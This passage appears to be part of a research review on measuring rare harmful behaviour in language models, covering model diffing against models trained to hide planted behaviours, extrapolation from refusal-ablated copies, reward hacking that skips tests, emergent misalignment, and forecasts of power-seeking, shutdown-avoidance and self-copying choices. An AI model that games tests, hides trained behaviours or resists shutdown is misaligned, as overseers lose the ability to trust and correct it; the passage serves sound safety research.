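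A test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The choice of text therefore affects which words appear, and a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that nothing changed.

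The matches are hints at best. "Math" counted as a match for the belief that reward models like answers which reassure the user that maths can be hard, and nobody would guess that belief from the word. The ranking also ignores how probable a token is, so a rise from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion counts as much as one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Still, Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than the one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which looks for traces of training in the models' activations. It did so even when the training data held twice as much ordinary text as planted material.

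*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses adversarial decoding, which derives from amplified sampling, to expose tokens that fine-tuning has made too unlikely to appear normally. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original or, if that is not available, with a model given a safety prompt. It was tested on Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked.

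Adversarial decoding performed as well as a method that works on the weights and keeps only the strongest component of what fine-tuning changed. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that the weight method succeeded for 85% to 98% of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. Success meant GPT-5 named the behaviour within ten guesses after reading 15 answers. Developers mostly train on examples and rewards, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to behaviours that arise by accident. The figures don't measure how often a model shows its behaviour.

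### Following a line back to the original model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, uses a similar formula to estimate a rate. It needs a second model in which the behaviour is common. For compliance with harmful requests, this is a copy of the original with its refusal direction removed, much like the steered model that Angell and colleagues used as a proposal. The tester samples from blends of the two:

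$$\ell_b = b\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-b)\,\ell_{\text{copy}}$$

The tester starts at $b = 0.95$ and moves towards the copy in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers from each blend, until at least half of the ten comply. The tester then works back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers per blend, and stops at the first blend where none comply. On a log scale, the compliance rates below 50% lie roughly on a straight line, which the tester extends to $b = 1$, the original model. If compliance is 10% at $b = 0.5$ and 1% at $b = 0.6$, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the estimated rate for the original model is one in a million.

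If compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, its log-odds would change in exact proportion to $b$. At small probabilities, log-odds nearly equal log probability, so a plot of log probability against $b$ would be nearly straight. The line bends as compliance becomes common, because a rate can't exceed 100%, so the method discards blends with compliance rates above 50%. For longer answers, a straight line isn't guaranteed.

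The published test used Qwen 3 4B and 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Only requests that the model never complied with in 100 samples were kept, and the goal was to predict which of them would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Extrapolation separated those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, though the version tested was a plain one that drew from the copy itself, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep their proposal close to the target.

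The 30-fold saving is for ranking requests, and a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would rank them equally well. Small errors also grow as the line is extended to the original model. In the example above, suppose that 2 of the 100 answers at $b = 0.6$ comply instead of 1, which happens nearly one time in five. A line through those two points then reaches 32 in a million at the original model instead of 1 in a million.

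Like importance sampling, extrapolation can miss a type of harmful answer. Suppose the original model refuses at first but then gives the information in one of every 100,000 answers, and blending leaves this rate unchanged. Answers that comply openly would far outnumber these at every blend the tester measures. The extrapolated line would still give an estimate of one in a million, when the true total was 11 in a million.

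Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) checked estimated failure rates against direct counts in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then reversed the resulting change in its logits until insecure code was common. Their method finds a suitable strength without judging any answers, draws 1,024 answers at that strength, and uses the failures' token probabilities to compute the slope of the line. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. With the same number of judged answers, a line through four measured points was typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for their method.

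The results depended heavily on the measurement point. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved it two units of strength away from the bend, 29 of 35 estimates were still within a factor of three, but only 6 were when they moved it one unit towards the bend.

They also checked whether the amplified failures were the ones that the fine-tuned model produces. In one programming task, that model failed in 5 of 50,000 direct samples, and none of those five programs appeared among the amplified failures. The estimate was still only 14% too low, but this must be partly luck, because one training step later the estimate for the same task was eight times too low. When the overlap was this poor, importance sampling from the same amplified answers usually did even worse, and was once about 77 times too low, but it was usually the more accurate method when the overlap was nearly complete. A large disagreement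 between the two estimates is therefore a reason to distrust both.

### From a candidate to a finding

Goodfire itself says that amplification is for detecting behaviours and that it overestimates their frequency. An amplified output may indicate a hidden shift, but to confirm this, the tester has to show how probable the behaviour is under both the old and new models.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tilts a model's logits to elicit a behaviour, then reports the average probability that the unmodified model gives to each token of the elicited answer. This helps weed out nonsense, but the average can stay high even when an important token is very unlikely. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 1 in a million, the average is still about 0.9.

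To measure the behaviour properly, the tester needs a fixed definition of it, a judge, the deployed system's decoding settings, and fresh samples. The first batch may overstate how often the behaviour occurs, because the tester chose to study it after seeing it there. If the behaviour is not too rare, the tester can sample both models directly. Otherwise, a moderately amplified model can serve as the proposal for importance sampling, since its token probabilities are known exactly.

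In the two-token example at a strength of 2, each harmful sample has a weight of about 0.00011 for the new model and 0.0000011 for the old one. If nine samples in a hundred are harmful, the estimated probability of harmful output is about 1 in 100,000 for the new model and 1 in 10 million for the old, so training raised it a hundredfold. The same calculation gives 1 in a billion for the odd token that amplification had raised to 50%, so a tester could ignore that token for most purposes.

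With real answers, the amplified model may miss a type of failure, as any proposal distribution can. So direct sampling is the only check that does not depend on the choice of proposal.

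## Does training move probabilities before it changes sampled outputs?

Log-probabilities can give early warning of a behaviour only if the behaviour becomes more likely well before it appears in samples. To see whether this happens, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and measure each one. Many of these studies concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model might add a comment to its program that makes faulty test software skip the tests. The experiments show that models often change internally before their outputs do, but provide little direct evidence about probabilities.

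### Importance sampling at successive checkpoints

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to estimate how often a model would reward hack while the rate was still close to zero. It built about 1,200 coding problems, each with a flaw in its test software and a hint about the flaw in the prompt. The group had first tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, but its Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all (EleutherAI, *Investigating reward hacking*). The group therefore fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of some exploits and tested it on others.

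GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers. EleutherAI's method, reasoning interpolation, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason and answer. In about a third of cases it still exploits the flaw, and its reasoning generally shows the intention.
3. Use the first few words of this reasoning as a prefill for the model under study, and let that model finish.
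4. Weight each resulting exploit by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the prefill, as in any importance sampling.

Because the donor's training examples contain no reasoning, its reasoning should stay close to what the original model might write. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 (about 1 in 7 million) and led to an exploit 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 (about 1 in 3 trillion) and led to an exploit 0.5% of the time.

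EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct samples, mostly 64 answers per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate in direct samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 1 billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the exploit rate in direct samples rose by half. The estimates came close only after exploits had become common, and then they exceeded 100%.

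The early estimates were too low because the donor's openings began with thoughts of cheating, whereas most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 17%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used its slope to predict whether each type of exploit would ever exceed a rate of 10%, which happened in six of 16 cases. Predictions from the first two checkpoints had an AUC of 0.90, and those from the first three ranked every case correctly. The log-probability of fixed example exploits did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

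This was an easy test, as EleutherAI says. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and maths data, so the task was mostly to use the trend to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not. Hacking was also already visible at the third checkpoint, where a thousand direct samples would have contained four or five exploits on average. EleutherAI does not report how well a trend in direct counts would have predicted the outcome.

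Four types of exploit are more informative because they did not appear in direct samples before checkpoint 25. For these, the estimates at the first four checkpoints were about 2 in a trillion, 7 in 100,000, 9 in 100 million and 8 in 10,000. The last was close to the direct rate of 10 in 10,000. The earlier estimates may reflect a real rise that direct samples missed, since about 4,000 clean answers can't rule out a rate below 8 in 10,000. But the estimates are too noisy to show when the rise began, because they increase by a factor of about 40 million and then fall almost a thousandfold.

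### Asking the model about exploits

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose test software had three flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. They asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The paper's PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three grades were at least 4.

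The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% around step 164. Beigi and colleagues examined 200 checkpoints from before that point. Among checkpoints with a current hacking rate below 5%, the lowest-scoring group had a rate of 5% twenty steps later, while the highest-scoring group had a rate of 37%. Low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%. The score therefore helped to forecast hacking better than the current rate alone could.

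However, a rate below 5% is not zero, and a few hundred samples would reveal a rate of 2%. In an example from the paper, the model used one of the exploits at step 40, but its explanations of exploits didn't pass the researchers' threshold until step 103. The score rose before hacking became common, which makes it useful as a warning, but the results don't show that it rises before the first hack.

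The score also measures what the model can explain, which is different from what it is likely to do. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues began training one copy on accurate tests instead. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. A high score can indicate that a model would quickly start hacking if training rewarded it, even when the current probability of hacking is low.

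Beigi and colleagues found the same three abilities in the model's activations a few steps earlier still. But they computed the directions for these abilities from a checkpoint at step 200, so a developer could not have used them during a first training run. Removing these directions cut hacking by 26 percentage points but also made ordinary failures more common.

### Activations at low doses of bad data

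Research on emergent misalignment has found that bad training data can change a model's activations even when there is too little of it to affect test results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. The researchers tracked a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. With 5% bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. They became visibly misaligned only with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

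An exploratory experiment on Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B found a similar gap. It mixed bad medical advice into good advice and measured how far activations at one layer moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. At a 5% dose of bad advice, they moved 28% as far as at a full dose, and at 10%, 45% as far. Judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to the original questions only at the full dose. After an AI agent searched for more revealing questions, judges flagged a meaningful share at a 50% dose. Some of the 28% may be ordinary variation, since two models trained on the same good advice with different random seeds would also differ.

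The toxic persona feature is better evidence than a general distance because it is known to affect behaviour. Strengthening it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. But both experiments compared separate models trained on different doses, so they don't show what changes first within one training run.

Activations and probe scores are not probabilities, and they could relate to the probability of a behaviour in many ways. Suppose a full dose raises the log-odds of a harmful answer from −12 to −1, or from 6 in a million to 27%. If log-odds change in proportion to activations, then moving the activations 28% of the way raises the log-odds to −8.9, a probability of about 1.3 in 10,000. That is a 22-fold rise, but a test of 1,000 answers would contain no harmful ones nearly nine times in ten. The probability could also stay at 6 in a million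 until the activations pass some threshold.

To find out, researchers would have to estimate the behaviour probability at each dose, by importance sampling or very large direct samples, and plot its log-odds against the activations. They would then have to check that the same curve holds for other models, including some trained on harmless data. The steering experiments on GPT-4o do not settle this because they used steering strong enough to make as many as 10% of answers incoherent, and a small change from training may have a very different effect.

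### First tokens and frequent checkpoints

First-token probabilities are easier to interpret. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 100 examples that included harmful ones. At the start, "I" was the most likely first token for every harmful request in the two Llama models and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it for almost all harmful requests within 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2-7B and within 10 to 15 steps in the other two models.

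The logit gap between "I" and "Sure" began to shrink at about the same time as the share of answers without refusal wording began to rise, so the gap gave no clear advance warning. One possible reason is that the gap varies between requests, and those with a small gap can switch to compliance almost at once, while the average gap is still large. Training this fast also leaves little time for any warning.

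The gap was still useful for choosing training data. Hu and colleagues used the original model to calculate whether training on each example would shrink the gap, then removed the most harmful examples. When harmful data was mixed into a set of dialogue summaries, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 98% of harmful requests without this filtering and 1% with it. So the direction of a small change in log-odds predicted which examples would later change the outputs.

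Emergent misalignment appears later in training than the skill being taught. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned for 40 steps to write insecure code, with a checkpoint every five steps. On average, the models had done 93% of their learning on this task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. These results come from judged answers, so the probability of misaligned answers may already have risen a great deal at a checkpoint that looked safe.

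*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports both sampled answers and log-probabilities for ten fixed pairs of answers from three fine-tuned models. When sampled, the models gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time. In each model, the misaligned answer had become more likely relative to the aligned one in nine of the ten pairs. The remaining pair did not show this change, even though the model's sampled answers were often misaligned. These measurements come from finished models, so they don't show whether the log-probabilities changed before the sampled answers did.

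Testing a model trained on only part of the data can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". A model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers trained the original model on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered 72% of prompts with that name in German. They think the ordinary lists make the name stand out as what distinguishes the German-speaking model's lists. In their simplified account, the share of the trait that the new model picks up is

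$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ is how similar the two kinds are, and $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and $q = 1$, the share is 3% without clean data and 76% with it. The absence of German answers could therefore hide a small rise in their probability, but Clarke and colleagues counted answers and did not test this.

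### When a smooth rise looks like a jump

A behaviour may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the choice of metric.

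Take a task whose answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected correct answers in 100 | Log-probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001 | −13.9 |
| 60% | 0.004 | −10.2 |
| 70% | 0.08 | −7.1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | −4.5 |
| 90% | 12 | −2.1 |
| 99% | 82 | −0.2 |

The probability of each correct token rises steadily, but the number of correct answers stays near zero for most of that time and then rises sharply. The log-probability shows the improvement from the start. A hidden shift is the same effect in harmful behaviour, which is a reason to expect probabilities to move before counts do.

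One signal can seem to lead another even when both depend on the same quantity, so claims about such leads need care. Suppose the log-odds of hacking start at −10 and rise by 0.1 at each step. The hacking rate reaches 25% at step 89. A score that followed the log-odds would be halfway to zero at step 50, when the hacking rate is only 0.7%. The score would seem to lead the hacking rate by 39 steps, although only one quantity is changing. The PRIME score's 40-step lead could arise in the same way, without the model first acquiring a separate ability.

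Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice tests also rose sharply once a model's average prediction error on its training text fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures that jumped at the same time during training.

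Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for both smooth trends and real jumps. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different random ways and retrained each version on text that was 10% exam questions. One group of models scored close to 0% on the exam and another scored 25% or more, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers measured log-probabilities. In related experiments on addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped.

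A smooth average over many training runs may therefore be a poor guide for a developer with only one run. But Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether log-probabilities rise gradually within a successful run.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) adds that predicting a multiple-choice answer also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options. Similarly, predicting whether a model refuses under greedy decoding requires predicting the probabilities of the alternative openings. Greedy decoding selects a harmful opening with a probability of 30% if three refusal openings have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if a single refusal opening has 70%.

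### Why a rise may speed up or stall

Reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce a behaviour that never occurs in its training samples. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what moves a hack's log-odds in an idealised version of such training, without sampling noise. If $z$ is the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer, it changes at the rate

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

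Here $p$ is the share of answers that the tests accept, and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The vectors $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the parameter changes that most quickly raise the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively.

The second term in the brackets grows with the share of hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself once it is common. While hacks are rare, this term is close to zero and the first term determines the direction of change. The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative if it does the opposite. A hack can therefore become more or less likely before training has ever rewarded it, and the direction can change as training continues.

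In an even simpler case, a model has only two possible answers and only the hack earns a reward. The hack's log-odds then rise at a rate of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the hack. Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as long as the next tenfold rise, and more than 8,000 times as long as going from 1% to 50%. Nearly all of the time therefore passes while the hack is too rare to show up in samples. In practice, a one-in-a-million hack would probably never appear in a training run that samples 60,000 answers, so only side effects of other learning could make the hack more likely.

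*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking starts anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the shortcut. Its explanation is that shortcuts that often accompany good answers early in training get reinforced along with them.

A model's initial probability of hacking is not enough to predict when hacking will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer before half of their answers were hacks. In one setting, sloppy programs that passed only the example tests were fairly common at first and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate.

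A low starting rate can still matter. In another experiment, large models fine-tuned on data with about 1% cheating hacked nearly 100% of the time after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while models without that fine-tuning did not.

Deng and colleagues got much better forecasts by combining log-odds with details of the training. Their simulator tracks the log-odds of correct answers and hacks for each problem, and learns from ten runs of a small model how rewards change them. For a larger model, its predictions of the median time at which hacks reached half of all answers were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs. But the simulator takes its starting probabilities from sampled answers. If none of them is a hack, it substitutes a small positive number, so it can't distinguish a starting rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

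### False alarms

An early indicator is of limited use if it also rises in training runs that turn out well. The PRIME score stayed high for 80 steps of training with accurate tests, while hacking remained rare. The score was a false alarm for hacking under those tests, but it correctly indicated how fast hacking would return under the flawed tests.

Whether an alarm is false can also depend on which behaviour the developer tests. One model trained to reward hack scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was more active. In other tests, the model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

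EleutherAI's early reinforcement learning runs come closer to a false alarm. The group measured hacking as the gap between scores on the flawed and accurate tests. This gap rose slowly but never became large in any run the group could afford. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed tests had missed.

In EleutherAI's later prediction test, two types of exploit stayed below 10% even in the model trained on exploits, and the trend ranked both correctly. But two cases without a false alarm are still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Researchers in these experiments never measured a behaviour's probability as it rose and then levelled off before the behaviour became visible, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

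Even a fairly accurate indicator would raise many false alarms if dangerous training runs are rare. Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 lead to serious hacking, and that the indicator flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous runs and 98 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. An alarm would therefore justify drawing more samples from the flagged run, which takes little compute, but usually not abandoning it.

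## Can a few hundred test prompts predict failures among millions?

Suppose a tester knows the exact behaviour probability for each of 1,000 test prompts, and all the probabilities are tiny. After release, users will send the model many millions of prompts, and a few may be far more likely to produce the behaviour than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast how high the highest probabilities among those prompts will be. Their method extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test, so it can give a warning even if no sampled output showed the behaviour.

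### Extrapolating from the highest values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate, from a few decades of records, how high a river will rise in the worst year of a thousand. Its central theorem resembles the one showing that averages tend to follow a bell curve. If the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern, that pattern belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers quantities with very heavy tails, such as wealth. The Weibull family covers quantities with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers much of what lies between.

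In the Gumbel case, each time the level rises by a fixed amount, the share of values above it falls by roughly the same factor. If a river passes 5 metres in one year in ten and 6 metres in one year in a hundred, it should pass 7 metres in about one year in a thousand. The highest values lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of values above them, and a forecaster can extend that line.

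A straight line through probabilities would eventually pass 100%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each prompt's behaviour probability $p$ into a score that has no upper limit:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that for high scores

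$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

and it finds $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in $n$ exceeds the score at which $S = 1/n$, so the forecast for $n$ prompts is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The paper prints the first of these with the sign of $b$ reversed.)

For example, a test might have 1,000 prompts whose ten highest scores lie on a line. Suppose the most dangerous prompt produces the behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous with probability 1 in a million. About one prompt in 1,000 is at least as dangerous as the first, and about one in 100 is at least as dangerous as the tenth. These two points give $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$.

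| Number of prompts | Behaviour probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

If the hundredfold rise between the first two rows had repeated with each row, the fourth would have reached 100%. On the transformed scale, each tenfold increase in prompts instead divides the exponent by 1.5, taking it from −6 to −4, then to −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2.

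The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the line had run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the forecast for a million prompts would have been 0.13%, 50 times lower. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel family is the right one. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used to train it rises, and drawing more prompts to find the worst is, like training, a kind of optimisation. This is a reason to try the formula, but only experiments can justify using it.

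### Chemical weapons and power-seeking

The largest experiments covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a piece of dangerous information. Jones and colleagues split these prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

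They compared their method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest behaviour probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
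| Chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

The line did better than the bell curve on all three, with by far the largest improvement on the share of dangerous prompts. It also gave false reassurance less often, forecasting too low a value for the highest probability 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In the longest extrapolation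 from a large test, from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten.

A separate experiment tested for misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set a model's role, for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. The model then answered two-option questions, 41 about gaining power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or its data elsewhere. One question offered a choice between analysing a government agency's existing policies and writing new ones. The behaviour probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

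The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include questions on which some test prompt had already made the misaligned option more likely than not, so no forecast was needed. On the remaining questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the line's advantage was much smaller. The line was again far better at forecasting how many system prompts would raise the misaligned option's probability above 50%. Its average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use, and the earlier evidence on option letters supports them.

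These simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that forecasting for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. The ten highest of 1,000 scores span a tenfold range of rarity. Extending the line to 90,000 prompts takes about two more tenfold steps, and extending it to a billion takes six. In another experiment, on choosing which of two models should write attack prompts, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

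### A fixed sentence in place of the behaviour

Most of the results on chemical and biological agents are based on the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which names a key ingredient or step, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues used this measure because sampling many answers to each of 1.9 million prompts would have taken a great deal of compute. As explained earlier, the probability of one sentence understates the probability of the behaviour. The size of that understatement can also change as the forecast extends to more prompts.

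Suppose the probabilities in the worked example were for such a sentence, and that it made up one in 1,000 of the harmful answers on every prompt. The behaviour itself would then have a probability of 10% on the most dangerous test prompt and 1 in 1,000 on the tenth most dangerous. A line through those values gives a forecast of 92% for a million prompts, while the line for the sentence gives 6.5%. Even for the sentence, 6.5% would be too high, because its probability could never exceed 1 in 1,000. No constant correction turns one forecast into the other.

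To estimate the share of dangerous prompts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single keyword, given the prompt and the words before it in the fixed sentence. The average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude therefore applies to a model that has already begun to write the harmful sentence, as it would have after a prefill.

A smaller experiment used sampled answers instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, or 500 times where harmful answers were scarce, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts, for deployments of up to 10,000, were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A forecast that simply reused the highest value in the test would have been off by a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three-quarters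 of the time. The paper doesn't report how often a forecast above 50% was a false alarm.

This is the best evidence that the method works for a behaviour and not just for a specific sentence, although a refusal that mentioned the keyword would also be counted as harmful. The evidence covers only prompts that were already fairly likely to produce harmful answers, because 100 answers cannot measure a probability much below 1%.

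### Twenty-five ways to ask

Angell and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed sentence and propose importance sampling instead, because it estimates the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. In April 2026 they applied it to the plain rewordings described earlier, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests, and found that rewording a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. Direct sampling of 100 answers also confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where 17% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 64% of their most harmful rewordings.

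A test with one wording per request can therefore miss much of the danger that the same request poses when worded differently. But some of the rewordings change the meaning. One user wanted help with a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording left out the trick. Part of the shift may come from rewordings that make requests sound more innocent.

Angell and colleagues then asked whether estimates for some of these prompts could predict the worst case among the others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. Their forecast fits no curve. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts whose behaviour probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

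$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts were close to the actual results at a range of thresholds, but this task was much easier than forecasting for millions of prompts. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and nearly all of its "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that none of them landed in the test set is about 1 in 7,500. Importance sampling also estimated the probabilities for both sets, so a type of harmful answer that it missed in the test would probably be missing from the deployment results too.

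Without a fitted curve, the forecast cannot go beyond the highest value in the test. If one of about 2,300 test prompts exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new prompts will. If no test prompt does, the formula gives a chance of zero. Combining importance sampling with the extrapolated line would avoid this. Angell and colleagues suggest the combination but do not test it in their experiment.

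### A rare kind of prompt

All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and ensure it holds in their experiments by drawing both sets from one pool. A forecast can still fail when the two distributions match.

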